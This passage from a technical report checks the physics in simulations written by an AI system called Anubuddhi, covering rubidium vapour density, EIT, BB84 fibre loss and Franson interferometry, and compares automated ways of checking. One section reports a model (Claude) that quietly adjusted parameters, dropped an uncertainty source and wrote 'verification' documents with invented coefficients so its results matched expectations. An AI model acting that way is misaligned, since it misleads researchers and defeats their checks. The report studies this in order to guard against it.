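Reference tables can contain errors too. A Caltech table of the same 1984 coefficients that Steck uses gives a constant for solid rubidium of 4.5857, where Steck has 4.857. The difference changes the pressure by a factor of 1.9. Solid and liquid rubidium must have the same vapour pressure at the melting point, and only Steck's value satisfies this to within a few percent, so Caltech's extra 5 is almost certainly a typing mistake. The error doesn't affect a cell at 50 °C, where the rubidium is liquid.

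### Slips that change the density by large factors

A program can go wrong at each step of the calculation, and each slip leaves an error of a characteristic size.

| Slip | Size of error | Density it gives at 50 °C (atoms per cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Treats torr as pascals | 133 times too low | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| Leaves out 2.881 and treats atmospheres as torr | 760 times too low | 1.9 × 10⁸ |
| Treats atmospheres as pascals | About 100,000 times too low | 1.4 × 10⁶ |
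| Converts from m³ to cm³ twice | 1 million times too low | 1.5 × 10⁵ |
| Leaves out the whole constant, 7.193 | 16 million times too low | 9,400 |
| Uses e instead of 10 as the base | 1,000 times too high | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Forgets to convert from m³ to cm³ | 1 million times too high | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Leaves out 4040/T | 3 trillion times too high | 4.7 × 10²³ |

Entering the temperature in degrees Celsius has an even larger effect, making the calculated pressure nearly 70 orders of magnitude too low. At that pressure, the cell would be empty.

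Leaving out 4040/T is the only error that gives a physically impossible value. The result is 40 times the density of solid rubidium, which is 1.53 grams, or 1.1 × 10²² atoms, per cubic centimetre, and a vapour cannot be denser than the metal it comes from. Some gas could have each of the other values at some temperature, so a user needs the reference value for 50 °C to reject them.

Rithvik suggests in the results section that the program left out a multiplying factor, and in the discussion that it left out the exponential terms. Based on the table, a missing factor is the more likely cause of the error. Leaving out the whole constant would give 9,400 atoms per cubic centimetre, which is within a factor of two of the simulated 16,030, while leaving out the exponential term would make the density far too high.

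Some versions of the vapour pressure equation start from a known pressure at a reference temperature and use the exponential to adjust it. Leaving out the exponential would then give the density at that temperature. With a reference temperature of 25 °C, the result would be only about 12 times too low.

None of the slips gives exactly 16,030, so the cause is still uncertain. Rithvik has published the simulation code, and reading the line that calculates the pressure should show the cause.

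### Carrying the corrected density forward

Rithvik expects that correcting the density would make the simulation show "textbook EIT". The paper doesn't calculate the new optical depth, so the figures from here on are this report's own, based on the paper's numbers and published data on rubidium.

*Temperature dependence of a warm ensemble based memory on quantum communication rates* (2026), which describes an EIT experiment in rubidium vapour at 795 nanometres, defines the optical depth as:

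OD = nσL

L is the length of the cell and σ is the absorption cross-section, the area of the beam that each atom effectively blocks. The paper on Anubuddhi doesn't give the cross-section, but its other numbers imply one:

σ = 0.00035/(16,030 × 7.5 cm) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ cm²

Steck lists this cross-section as 2.907 × 10⁻⁹ cm² for a rubidium atom at rest. It is the area of a disc about 0.6 micrometres across, far larger than the atom.

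Correcting the density makes the optical depth 9.2 million times larger:

OD = 1.47 × 10¹¹ × 2.907 × 10⁻⁹ × 7.5 ≈ 3,200

Rithvik expects an optical depth of 10 to 100, so the program's value of 3,200 would now be too high instead of too low. Without the coupling laser, the transmission through the cell would be exp(−3,200), which is too small for Python's usual number format, so the program would store it as zero. The simulation also divides by this transmission to calculate how many times the coupling laser increases it. Dividing by zero could crash the program or produce an infinite improvement.

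The published numbers already showed a sign of this second error. Rithvik describes the density as 10⁶ or 10⁷ times too low but the optical depth as only 10⁵ times too low. If only the density were wrong, the two factors would be equal.

### Moving atoms absorb less

The cross-section for an atom at rest is too large to use for a warm gas. An atom at rest absorbs light only within a few megahertz of its resonant frequency. For the 795-nanometre line of rubidium-87, Steck gives a natural width Γ of 5.75 megahertz. At 50 °C, the atoms typically move at 176 metres per second along the beam, some towards the laser and some away from it. The resulting Doppler shift is 221 megahertz, so most of the atoms are off resonance at any moment.

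The full width of the spread, measured at half its maximum height, is:

W = √(8 ln 2 × kT/m)/λ

For a rubidium-87 atom, whose mass m is 1.443 × 10⁻²⁵ kilograms, this gives 521 megahertz. At 24.8 °C, the same formula agrees with the 0.51 gigahertz that *An artificial Rb atom in a semiconductor with lifetime-limited linewidth* (2015) gives for the 780-nanometre line.

When W is much larger than Γ, this Doppler broadening multiplies the peak cross-section by:

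√(π ln 2) × Γ/W = 1.48 × 5.75/521 ≈ 0.016

The optical depth falls from 3,200 to about 50, in the middle of Rithvik's expected range.

Rithvik lists Doppler broadening among the effects missing from the simulation, but not as a reason to expect a lower optical depth. The paper also gives the width as 323 megahertz, which is 1.6 times too small. Using that width would give an optical depth of 84 instead of about 50, so either value would pass an order-of-magnitude check.

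### The wrong spectral line

An optical depth of 50 passes the check but is still about nine times too high. Rubidium has two strong absorption lines, D1 at 795 nanometres and D2 at 780. Anubuddhi's probe is on the D1 line, but the cross-section of 2.907 × 10⁻⁹ cm² is for the strongest transition of the D2 line. That cross-section also assumes circularly polarised light that has already moved all the atoms into a single quantum state.

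The simulated optical depth suggests that the program used the D2 value. For an ideal two-level atom, the cross-section is 3λ²/2π, which at 795 nanometres would have given an optical depth of 0.00036 instead of the simulated 0.00035. The difference is only one unit in the last digit, so the evidence is weak.

For the D1 line and linearly polarised light, Steck gives a cross-section of 1.006 × 10⁻⁹ cm². Two further factors reduce it:

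- The upper level of the line is split in two, with a gap wider than the Doppler broadening, so a laser tuned to one part gets only half of the absorption strength.
- The probe acts on atoms in the higher of two ground levels, which contains five of the eight ground states. If the atoms are spread evenly over these states, five-eighths of them can absorb the probe.

Together with Doppler broadening, these factors give:

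σ = 1.006 × 10⁻⁹ × 1/2 × 5/8 × 0.016 ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹² cm²

The optical depth is then about 5.6. The more detailed formula of Siddons and colleagues gives the same result for the same density. They tested their theory on a rubidium cell, also 75 mm long. For the D2 line at 16.5 °C, the measured and predicted transmission typically differed by less than 0.2%.

Measurements in EIT experiments also support the lower figure. *Comparative study of light storage in antirelaxation-coated and buffer-gas-filled alkali vapor cells* (2023) used 75 mm cells of rubidium-85, the other natural isotope, and reports an optical depth of 0.75 at room temperature and 6 at 45 °C. This eightfold rise is close to the increase in vapour density over that range.

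The table shows how each correction changes the result.

| Calculation | Density (atoms per cm³) | Cross-section (cm²) | Optical depth | Probe light transmitted without EIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anubuddhi's simulation | 16,030 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00035 | 99.97% |
| With the right density | 1.47 × 10¹¹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 3,200 | None |
| With Doppler broadening too | 1.47 × 10¹¹ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 50 | About 1 photon in 10²² |
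| With the right spectral line too | 1.47 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 5.6 | 0.4% |

The original density error was so large that it hid two errors in the opposite direction. Ignoring the atoms' motion made the cross-section about 60 times too large, and using the wrong line made it another nine times too large. Together, these two errors raised the simulated optical depth by a factor of about 570, so it was only about 16,000 times too low, although the density was 9.2 million times too low.

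### Rechecking the expected range

The corrected optical depth of 5.6 is below the 10 to 100 that Rithvik says EIT needs, but that range is too strict in this case. At that depth, the gas absorbs 99.6% of the probe light, which leaves plenty of absorption for the coupling laser to remove. The 2023 light-storage experiment also worked with optical depths of 6 and below.

If the user still wanted an optical depth of 10, warming the cell to about 57 °C should be enough. The design's temperature controller goes up to 80 °C, where the optical depth would be over 50. *A practical guide to electromagnetically induced transparency in atomic vapor* (2022) lists this simple way of controlling density with a heater as one advantage of vapour cells over cold-atom experiments.

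But a higher optical depth isn't always better. Phillips, Gorshkov and Novikova (2008), in *Optimal light storage in atomic vapor*, used EIT to store light pulses in warm rubidium. Their results agreed well with theory at optical depths below 25, but above that the storage was less efficient than predicted. *Temperature dependence of a warm ensemble based memory on quantum communication rates* also notes that at high densities the atoms can reabsorb the light, which increases losses.

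### Other numbers to check again

The figure of 5.6 applies only to a weak probe, because a strong one changes the atoms' states and so reduces the absorption. Siddons and colleagues found that, to count as weak, a beam about 2 mm wide had to have an intensity of about a thousandth of the saturation intensity, the level at which an atom's absorption starts to drop substantially.

Anubuddhi's simulation uses a probe laser with a Rabi frequency, a measure of how strongly it drives the atoms, of 26.5 megahertz. By a relation in Steck, this is about 39 times the saturation intensity, or roughly 40,000 times the weak-probe limit. Rithvik also notes that the probe is too strong. In a simple model of a Doppler-broadened gas, absorption falls by a factor of √(1 + 39), or about 6, which would reduce the optical depth to about 0.9. A filter could easily dim the probe in a laboratory, but the simulation's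 results would not apply to the dimmed beam.

An expert's correction needs the same checks as the model's output. For example, Rithvik also predicts that, with the right density, the gas would be transparent over a frequency range of 1 to 10 megahertz. The paper estimates this width as Ω²/Γ, where Ω is the Rabi frequency of the coupling laser. In the simulation, Ω is 265 megahertz and Γ is 6 megahertz, so the formula gives about 12,000 megahertz, over a thousand times the predicted width. The formula isn't reliable for such a strong coupling laser in a warm gas, but the prediction doesn't follow from it.

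The simulated EIT effect is also suspiciously small. If the coupling laser had made the gas perfectly transparent, the transmission would have risen from 99.965% to 100%, a change of 0.035 percentage points. Rithvik reports a contrast of 0.0006%. The paper doesn't define contrast, but if it means the change in transmission, the coupling laser removed only about 2% of the absorption. If it means that change divided by the sum of the two transmissions, another common definition, the laser removed about 3%. Yet the atoms' fidelity to the non-absorbing state was 99.997%.

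If the coupling laser removed only 2% of the absorption at an optical depth of 5.6, the transmission would rise from about 0.38% to 0.42%. The corrected program might therefore still show almost no EIT, even with a realistic density and cross-section. The design's choice of laser transitions is also flawed, which could prevent EIT in a real cell. The user would have to rerun the program with the corrected values to find out what it predicts, and compare the density, optical depth, transmission and contrast with one another.

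## Which errors pass the checks, and which correct values fail them

An order-of-magnitude check tests only the size of a number, so it misses errors of a few percent, values that belong to a different apparatus, and some design errors. For example, the two lasers in Anubuddhi's EIT design drive the atoms to different excited states, but EIT needs a shared one. Checking densities, count rates or efficiencies would not reveal this, and the design would still fail if its vapour density and optical depth were corrected. A check can also reject correct values if its range is out of date or its reference value is wrong.

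### Two lasers without a shared level

As *A practical guide to electromagnetically induced transparency in atomic vapor* explains, EIT involves three energy levels, two of which connect to a common third. In the version that Anubuddhi attempted, levels 1 and 2 are ground levels and level 3 is an excited one. The probe laser drives atoms from level 1 to level 3, and the coupling laser drives them from level 2 to level 3. An atom can be in a superposition of levels 1 and 2, with amplitudes c₁ and c₂. How strongly the lasers drive it to level 3 depends on the sum:

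Ω₁c₁ + Ω₂c₂

Here Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the Rabi frequencies of the probe and coupling lasers. If c₁ is proportional to −Ω₂ and c₂ to Ω₁, the two terms cancel. The atom then absorbs light from neither laser, which is why physicists call this superposition a dark state.

In Anubuddhi's design, the 795-nanometre probe drives atoms from one ground level to the excited state 5P₁/₂. The 780-nanometre coupling laser drives them from the other ground level to a different excited state, 5P₃/₂. The second term of the sum therefore describes a fourth level, so nothing cancels the first term and the atoms keep absorbing the probe.

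The coupling laser might even make the gas more opaque. It excites atoms from their ground level, and some fall into the level the probe acts on. With a weak probe, the share of atoms that can absorb its light could rise from five-eighths to nearly all.

The simulation could not reveal the problem because it modelled a three-level atom in which both lasers couple to the same excited level. The near-perfect dark state it produced applies to that atom, not the one in the design. Rithvik calls the design viable with proper parameters.

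Comparing the two laser frequencies does expose the error. Their difference has to match the spacing of the two ground levels, which is 6.8 gigahertz in rubidium-87. Light at 780 and 795 nanometres differs by about 7,000 gigahertz, a thousand times too much. Rithvik mentions the 6.8 gigahertz when criticising how the program scanned the lasers, but doesn't compare it with the lasers' wavelengths.

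A user who doesn't know this rule can still draw the energy levels, add an arrow for each laser and compare the drawing with a working experiment. The experiment in *Doppler-free spectroscopy in driven three-level systems* used the same two ground levels of rubidium-87, but its probe and control lasers both drove transitions to the same excited level.

Correcting the design would change what the laboratory has to buy. With the coupling laser also at 795 nanometres, the two wavelengths would be only 0.014 nanometres apart. The design combines the beams with a mirror that reflects 780 nanometres and transmits 795, and blocks the coupling light with a filter with a 3-nanometre bandwidth. Neither part can separate such similar beams, so the experimenter would need another method, such as giving them different polarisations.

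### The right number for the wrong wavelength

In the BB84 simulation, the share of photons that contributed to the key was very close to the expected share, but both figures assume the same fibre loss, 0.2 decibels per kilometre. Their agreement shows only that the program multiplied its inputs correctly, although it made the simulation look like one of the most reliable in the study.

A loss of 0.2 decibels per kilometre is an ordinary value for telecom fibre carrying light at 1,550 nanometres. The design sends light at 850 nanometres. At such wavelengths most of the loss comes from Rayleigh scattering, in which tiny variations in the density of the glass deflect the light. *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (2026) gives the rule that this scattering is proportional to 1/λ⁴, so shorter wavelengths lose much more light:

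0.2 × (1,550/850)⁴ ≈ 2.2 decibels per kilometre

Over 10 km the loss is 22 decibels, so 0.6% of the photons arrive. The simulated transmission of 63% is about 100 times too high.

Published values support the estimate. *Quantum Cryptography*, a review of secure communication with photons, gives a loss of about 2 decibels per kilometre for special fibres at around 800 nanometres. Another paper with the same title gives about 3 decibels per kilometre for wavelengths of 600 to 800 nanometres. The table shows how these losses affect a short link and a long one.

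| Wavelength | Loss per km | Arrives after 1 km | Arrives after 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 nm, as in the design | 0.2 dB | 95% | 63% |
| 850 nm, from the scattering rule | 2.2 dB | 60% | 0.6% |
| Around 800 nm, from the review | 2 dB | 63% | 1% |
| 600 to 800 nm, from the other paper | 3 dB | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1,300 nm | 0.35 dB | 92% | 45% |
| 1,550 nm | 0.2 dB | 95% | 63% |

The error matters because the key would grow 100 times more slowly at the realistic loss than at the simulated one. The encoder takes a microsecond to switch between polarisations, so it can send at most a million pulses per second, with an average of 0.1 photons each. The detectors would register about 44,000 of these photons per second at the simulated loss, but only about 430 at the realistic loss. The four detectors together also produce 400 dark counts per second, so the link could still work only if the electronics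 ignored everything that arrives between pulses.

A user who looks up "fibre loss" and finds 0.2 dB/km will accept that value in a program set to 850 nm, even though it applies at 1,550 nm. Recording the wavelength next to each reference value prevents this error. The user can also change the wavelength in the program from 850 to 1,550 nm. If the loss stays the same, the program has a fixed number where it needs a formula or a table.

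The design combines the low fibre loss of one wavelength with the high detector efficiency of another. Each value is realistic, but no single wavelength offers both. Moving the laser to 1,550 nanometres would not fix the design, because its silicon detectors barely respond there. A user who checks each component against its own data sheet will miss this kind of conflict.

### A 6% error that changes the conclusion

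In a Franson interferometer, each photon of a pair enters its own interferometer, with a short path and a long one. Nobody can tell when the pair was created, so the case where both photons take the short path can't be distinguished from the one where both take the long path. The two cases interfere, so the coincidence rate rises and falls as the experimenter changes the phases of the interferometers.

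Anubuddhi's simulation reported a visibility of 0.7059 and a CHSH value of 2.12. Quantum mechanics allows CHSH values up to 2.83, so 2.12 looks unremarkable. But the visibility V limits the CHSH value. *Weak Gravitational Field Effects On Large-Scale Optical Interferometric Bell Tests* (2019) gives the correlation between the two photons as:

E = V cos(α + β)

α and β are the phases of the two interferometers. A CHSH test uses two settings of each, which gives four correlations. The best choice is α at 45° or −45° and β at 0° or 90°. Three of the correlations are then V/√2 and the fourth is −V/√2. Adding the first three and subtracting the fourth gives:

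S = 4V/√2 = 2√2 × V

With V at 0.7059, S can't exceed 1.997. The program's 2.12 is only 6% higher, but it crosses the threshold of 2.

Rithvik noticed this conflict and also pointed to a second supposed error. Three of the simulated correlations were all −0.884, which the paper calls physically impossible because different settings must give different correlations. This objection is wrong, since by the formula the best settings make three of the four correlations equal. The values are impossible because a correlation cannot exceed the visibility in magnitude, and 0.884 is 25% larger than the visibility of 0.706. The fourth correlation was also wrong. It must have been about −0.53 to give a total of 2.12, but at the best settings it has the opposite sign from the other three.

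A range that spans a factor of ten is too wide to catch these errors. The user has to know the exact relation between the two numbers, or ask for the four correlations and work through the sum. The accuracy a check needs depends on the decision the number will inform. An error of a factor of two may be harmless for a laser's photon flux, but a CHSH value near 2 needs to be checked to within a few percent or better.

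### A threshold mistaken for a maximum

The visibility failed no test in the paper. Rithvik praises it for matching a "theoretical Franson limit" of 1/√2, or 0.7071, to within 0.2%, but no such limit exists. Chiao, Kwiat and Steinberg (1995), in *Quantum Nonlocality in Two-Photon Experiments at Berkeley*, derive an ideal visibility of 100% for this experiment. The CHSH value exceeds 2 only when the visibility is above 1/√2, so a result just below that threshold means the experiment narrowly fails to demonstrate the CHSH violation it is meant to show.

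Measurements confirm that 1/√2 (about 70.7%) is not the maximum visibility. *Nonlocal cancellation of dispersion in Franson interferometry* (2013) reports a visibility of 99.6%. *High-Visibility Franson Interference Enabled by Passive Photonic Integrated Interferometers at Telecom Wavelengths* (Emadi, Ribezzo and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.1% from a curve fitted to the data and 95.2% from the raw counts.

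The simulation's other results support the same conclusion. Its output state was perfectly entangled, and it left out dark counts, accidental coincidences and timing errors, so nothing in it should have lowered the visibility below 1. The program may have included 1/√2 as a fixed factor. If so, the close agreement shows only that the code contains the same mistake the reviewer made.

The 70.7% visibility threshold for violating Bell's inequality depends on assumptions about which photons are counted. Physicists who reported a visibility of 66% in a related experiment described it as approaching that threshold. *Comment on "Franson Interference Generated by a Two-Level System"* (2017) argues that the threshold applies only if the experimenter keeps every photon, whereas a Franson experiment has to discard half of them on average. A stricter test needs a different inequality with three settings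 on each side. Chiao and colleagues state that their threshold requires "certain reasonable assumptions about uncounted photons".

The same simulation reversed a design rule. When one photon takes the short path and the other takes the long path, they arrive at different times, and the experimenter has to reject them. Chiao and colleagues rejected them with a narrow coincidence window. Their paths differed by 63 cm, which delays one photon by about 2.1 nanoseconds. Emadi and colleagues used a delay of 0.8 nanoseconds and counted photons that arrived within 0.1 nanoseconds of each other.

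In Anubuddhi's design, the delay is 0.1 nanoseconds and the window is 2 nanoseconds, so the counter accepts all four combinations of paths. Only two of them interfere, and their contribution to the coincidence rate varies as 2 − 2cos φ, where φ is the combined phase. The other two contribute a constant 2. The total is 4 − 2cos φ, which ranges from 2 to 6, so the visibility can't exceed (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. The simulated visibility of 0.706 is above that limit, although a well-designed Franson experiment should produce a higher value.

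Rithvik lists a delay shorter than the coincidence window among the critical conditions that the simulation satisfied, but the delay should be longer than the window. Lengthening the path difference from 3 cm to about a metre would give a delay of 3.3 nanoseconds and satisfy the corrected condition.

To avoid comparing a prediction with the wrong kind of value, the user should record whether each reference value is a maximum, a minimum, a threshold or a typical result. It also helps to ask how better equipment would change the result. Better equipment would raise the visibility, so if a check treats 0.707 as perfect, the user should look for measurements above it.

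### A guess that falls in the right range

The frequency converter's simulated efficiency of 5.9% depends on an arbitrary coupling constant of 0.3, and Rithvik calls it "essentially a guess". Yet it is within a factor of ten of most of the expected range. The same paper describes the overall efficiency, 2.8% after fibre and detector losses, as a plausible order of magnitude.

A rough reconstruction from the published settings shows how little the 5.9% means. The program represents the pump laser by a state with 100 photons on average and lets it interact with the telecom photon for one unit of time. If the coupling constant is g and the pump has n photons, the probability of conversion is:

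sin²(g√n)

Averaging this over the usual random spread in n gives the efficiencies in the table.

| Coupling constant g | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 71% |
| 0.15 | 99% |
| 0.20 | 82% |
| 0.25 | 36% |
| 0.30 | 4% |

The last value is close to the program's 5.9%, and the difference may arise because such a program has to cap photon numbers. If the model had used 0.2 instead of 0.3, the paper would have reported an efficiency of about 80%. The efficiency at 0.3 is low because the photon has been converted to visible light and then almost completely converted back, so a weaker pump laser would convert more photons in this program.

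A guessed efficiency that happens to be reasonable will pass a comparison with measured values, but changing an input that should affect the efficiency can reveal the guess. The converter's crystal is periodically poled lithium niobate, which works well only near one temperature. Emadi and colleagues used crystals of the same type to convert light from 1,560 to 780 nanometres, and the output fell to half its peak when the temperature was less than 2 °C from the optimum. The exact width of the temperature range depends on the crystal and the wavelengths, but moving Anubuddhi's crystal from 95 to 105 °C should change the efficiency a lot, whereas in the simulation it would change nothing.

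This test takes a few minutes and needs no reference value. The user only has to know which inputs should affect the result and whether each effect should be large or small.

### Output adjusted to pass the check

A number can also pass because the model changed it until it passed. Schwartz found several examples by checking the details while guiding Claude through the particle physics calculation. When results disagreed with expectations, Claude often adjusted parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the error, and didn't tell Schwartz.

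Schwartz had asked for a plot of a prediction as a curve, surrounded by a band showing three sources of uncertainty. The model dropped one source as too large and smoothed the curve to make it look better. The plot looked just as a physicist would hope. The correct version, which Schwartz obtained after many further checks, looked similar, so nobody could have told the two apart by eye.

The model's reports of its own checks were unreliable too. When asked to confirm that its formulas agreed with a simpler known calculation, it wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. It also tended to stop looking for errors after finding one. Under pressure, it eventually gave the answer Schwartz seemed to want, whether or not it could justify that answer.

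The paper's most serious mistake was its central formula, which the model had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first, then spent hours confirming it. Like the fibre loss in the BB84 design, the formula was correct in a different setting.

A check works because correct values usually pass it and wrong ones usually don't. This difference shrinks if the model changes wrong values until they pass. In the earlier made-up example, 10% of all values were grossly wrong, compared with 1.2% of those that passed. The table shows what happens if the model adjusts some of the wrong values that would otherwise fail.

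| Failing errors that the model adjusts until they pass | Still wrong after a pass |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| Half | 6.0% |
| All | 10.5% |

In the last case, the check is slightly worse than useless. It lets every error through but still rejects some correct values.

If the user tells the model that "the pair rate should be between 10⁴ and 10⁶ per second", the model can choose a conversion efficiency that produces a rate in that range, and the user learns nothing from finding it there. The rate might also be correct for a different crystal from the one in the experiment, or the program might have two errors that cancel.

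The user can still give the model some reference values. A measured efficiency for the right crystal, for example, will improve the simulation. But once the model has a value, that value can no longer serve as an independent check. The user might therefore supply the crystal's efficiency and hold back the expected count rate, the accidental coincidence rate and the ratio of coincidences to single counts to check the results.

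When a value fails, it is better to ask the model which line of code produced it than to tell it the expected number. The user can then compare the old and new versions of the program. Unlike a new factor of 0.0001 with the comment "calibration", a corrected unit conversion has an explanation that someone else can check, and it usually changes several results at once.

Schwartz found the remaining errors with standard tests from the field, such as simplifying the new formula to a case with a known answer. Schwartz had to name each test for the model, which then carried it out in about five minutes. Each test revealed mistakes in the equations or the code. These tests are harder to pass by changing one constant, because the formula has to agree with the known result over a range of inputs.

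Schwartz's account describes only one model doing a theoretical calculation, and it doesn't include a count of how often the model adjusted its results. Newer models may do this less, or in ways that are harder to notice, but withholding some checks from the model is a useful precaution in either case.

### Limits that go out of date

A check can also reject a correct value. A new device can far exceed a range based on older ones, as the thin-film lithium niobate chips did for photon pairs. In optical fibre, even an apparent hard limit turned out to be wrong.

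For decades, the lowest possible loss in a glass fibre seemed to be about 0.14 decibels per kilometre, at wavelengths near 1,550 nanometres. Rayleigh scattering increases the loss at shorter wavelengths, and the glass absorbs more light at longer ones. According to *Beyond Silica Assumptions*, four decades of work lowered the record loss by only about 30%. A physicist could reasonably have treated any value below 0.14 as an error.

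Hollow-core fibres avoid most of the scattering because light travels through a hollow centre instead of solid glass. Their reported loss fell from 0.65 decibels per kilometre in 2019 to 0.174 in 2022, and later to 0.091 in a fibre 15 km long. *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026) gives 0.040 as the lowest reported loss and describes a 266 km link with a loss of 0.10 decibels per kilometre, including losses at the joints between its sections.

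The old limit is still correct for solid glass, but it doesn't apply to every optical fibre. It therefore helps to record the reason for a limit along with its value. A user who has written "Rayleigh scattering in solid glass" next to the 0.14 can see that the limit doesn't apply to a hollow core.

The hollow-core link's loss of 0.10 decibels per kilometre is well within an order of magnitude of the 0.14 limit for solid fibre, but loss is in an exponent, so the ratio of transmitted light grows with distance. Over 266 km, the link transmits about 12 times as much light as a solid fibre at that limit would, and about 460 times as much as ordinary fibre at 0.2 decibels per kilometre. A correct prediction for this link would therefore fail a check based on ordinary fibre by more than two orders of magnitude.

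### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

The best-known story about a computer rejecting correct data is about the Antarctic ozone hole. In the popular version, NASA's software discarded a satellite's low ozone readings as errors, and the agency realized it had missed the hole only when it rechecked its data after British scientists announced the discovery in May 1985.

Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to trace this story. Several colleagues had heard it, and a German newspaper had printed a version in 1987, but nobody could provide any facts. Richard McPeters, who led NASA's ozone processing team, then wrote to Pukelsheim that the story was a myth. He said it began when a colleague who had not worked on the ozone data gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

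According to McPeters's letter, the software marked any reading below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong but did not delete it. Dobson units measure the total ozone above a point on the ground. The threshold seemed reasonable because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983.

In mid-1984, the team processed the readings from October 1983 and noticed a sudden increase in these flags. McPeters's letter dates this to July, while *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) puts it in June. Processing began in August, according to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. All three dates are well before the British paper.

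The team first suspected the satellite, which had already outlived its planned one-year life. They compared its readings with the only Antarctic ground measurements they had, from the South Pole. That station reported about 300 Dobson units, a normal value, while the satellite had measured fewer than 180. But the station's readings were wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, and the data later proved impossible to correct. The British station's readings, which would have supported the satellite's, were not in the international archive.

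New data from the South Pole in October 1984 confirmed the low satellite values. The team submitted a summary of its results to a conference late that year, several months before the British paper appeared. It presented its first map of the hole in August 1985.

The popular story is partly true. Bhartia and McPeters explain that the software relied on 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, which covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range, which led to a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica. To recover the low values, the team extrapolated the profiles to lower totals. The resulting maps were not exact, but later versions based on measured profiles showed the same pattern.

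The correct ozone readings failed two checks. They were outside a range based on past measurements, and they disagreed with incorrect ground readings used as a reference. Theory gave no reason to trust them either, since scientists expected the world's total ozone to fall by only about 1% per decade. The disagreement with the ground readings did more damage, because it gave the team a reason to doubt what they had found, whereas the range check had flagged the readings and led the team to investigate.

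The same approach can keep a user from discarding an unusual but correct prediction made by an AI-written simulation. The user keeps the value, notes which limit it broke and looks for a second reference value from a different source. The pattern of failures also helps show whether the values are errors. The satellite's flags were concentrated over Antarctica in one season, whereas random errors would have scattered them over the globe. If a simulation's pair rate is above the expected range only for one new type of crystal, and a hand calculation from that crystal's measured properties gives a similar rate, the range probably needs correcting.

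## Letting software or another model do the checking

Someone who runs dozens of simulations will want a program or a second model to do at least part of the checking. The table compares four ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | When it checks | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges in the prompt, and a model that reviews the code | Before the code runs | Unrealistic inputs, missing components, unsuitable methods | Wrong values that the program calculates |
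| Fixed rules and unit-aware code | During and after the run | Mixed-up units, values beyond a limit | Any error without a rule |
| A model that audits a finished plan | Before anyone builds it | Parts that don't work together | Flaws that take several steps to infer |
| A validator agent inside a simulation system | After each stage of the work | Unfinished or inconsistent results | Errors in its own understanding of the physics |

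### Ranges in the prompt and a review before the run

Anubuddhi's free-form mode, which produced three of the four simulations with gross errors, has six stages:

1. A model sorts the experiment into one of four areas of physics.
2. The model writes the code, following a 4,800-character prompt that lists software libraries, realistic ranges and common mistakes.
3. A model reviews the code before it runs. It checks whether the method suits the experiment, the main components are present, the parameters are realistic and the mathematics is sound.
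4. An ordinary computer runs the approved code, with a limit of 30 seconds.
5. A model compares the code and its output with the design and gives the alignment score.
6. If the run fails or the score is below 6, the model repairs the faulty parts. The system allows up to three rounds and goes back to an earlier version if a repair lowers the score.

The review in stage 3 stopped about 30% of first drafts. One error it can catch is an impossible amount of squeezing, which means reducing the noise in one property of light while increasing it in another. The prompt sets a limit of 15 decibels, a 32-fold reduction in noise. The system rejected designs with 68 decibels, which would be about a six-million-fold reduction. Rithvik doesn't report how many of the stopped drafts were wrong.

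According to Rithvik, the gross errors got through because a reviewer can see the 68 decibels in the code but not a calculated value such as a vapour density, which doesn't exist until the program runs.

Timing can't be the whole explanation, because in stage 5 the model has the program's output, and the hyperentangled source still scored 9, well above the threshold for repairs. A review after the run therefore helps only if the reviewer has something to compare the results with.

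Rithvik proposes checking the values from each run against a database of atomic data, crystal efficiencies and detector specifications. If a value didn't match, the model would receive both numbers and a hint about the likely cause, then correct the code and run it again. The paper also suggests comparing results with exact solutions where these exist, and testing each type of simulation against published experiments. All of this is future work, so there are no results yet.

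The database would need precise definitions. If its entry for a BBO crystal were 10⁻⁷, which the paper calls normal in one place, the efficiency behind both impossible photon rates would have passed the check. A limit on detector counts would still have caught those rates. The feedback would reveal the expected answers to the model, so some reference values should be kept out of the feedback and used as independent checks.

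### Units libraries and fixed rules

A units library, such as Pint for Python, attaches a unit to each number and carries it through the calculation. If a program tries to add a length to a time, the library raises an error. When a program calculates a density in atoms per cubic centimetre from a pressure in torr, the library applies the factor of 133.3 between torr and pascals and the factor of a million between cubic metres and cubic centimetres.

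This works only if the unit labels are right. The vapour pressure formula gives a number without units, and whoever writes the code has to label it as torr. If they label it as pascals instead, the library raises no error and the density comes out 133 times too low.

A units library also can't detect a missing factor that has no unit. If the program leaves the constant 7.193 out of the vapour pressure formula, the result still has units of pressure, but it is 16 million times too low. A crystal's conversion efficiency is a pure number, so the library accepts 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹² alike. Most libraries treat angles as pure numbers, so they can miss a factor of 2π.

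Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents*, describe two bugs that arose when their agents simulated how retinal, the light-sensitive molecule in the eye, changes shape when it absorbs light. Some programs used energies in electronvolts where the software expected atomic units, which made the energies 27 times too high. A units library would prevent this error. Other programs left out the minus sign in the formula for kinetic energy, which a units library would not catch because the units stay the same.

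Rules that compare results with limits or ranges catch many of the errors that unit checks can't. The table shows how both kinds of check perform on errors from earlier sections.

| Error | Units library | Rule for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Torr treated as pascals | Prevents it, if the labels are right | Catches it |
| Constant missing from the vapour pressure formula | Misses it | Catches it |
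| 2.7 billion counts per detector | Misses it | Catches it |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of 10³² per second | Catches the leftover unit | Catches it |
| Fibre loss for the wrong wavelength | Misses it | Catches it only if the rule takes the wavelength into account |
| EIT lasers that don't share an excited level | Misses it | Catches it only if someone writes a rule for the difference between the laser frequencies |

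### Keeping the model away from the numbers

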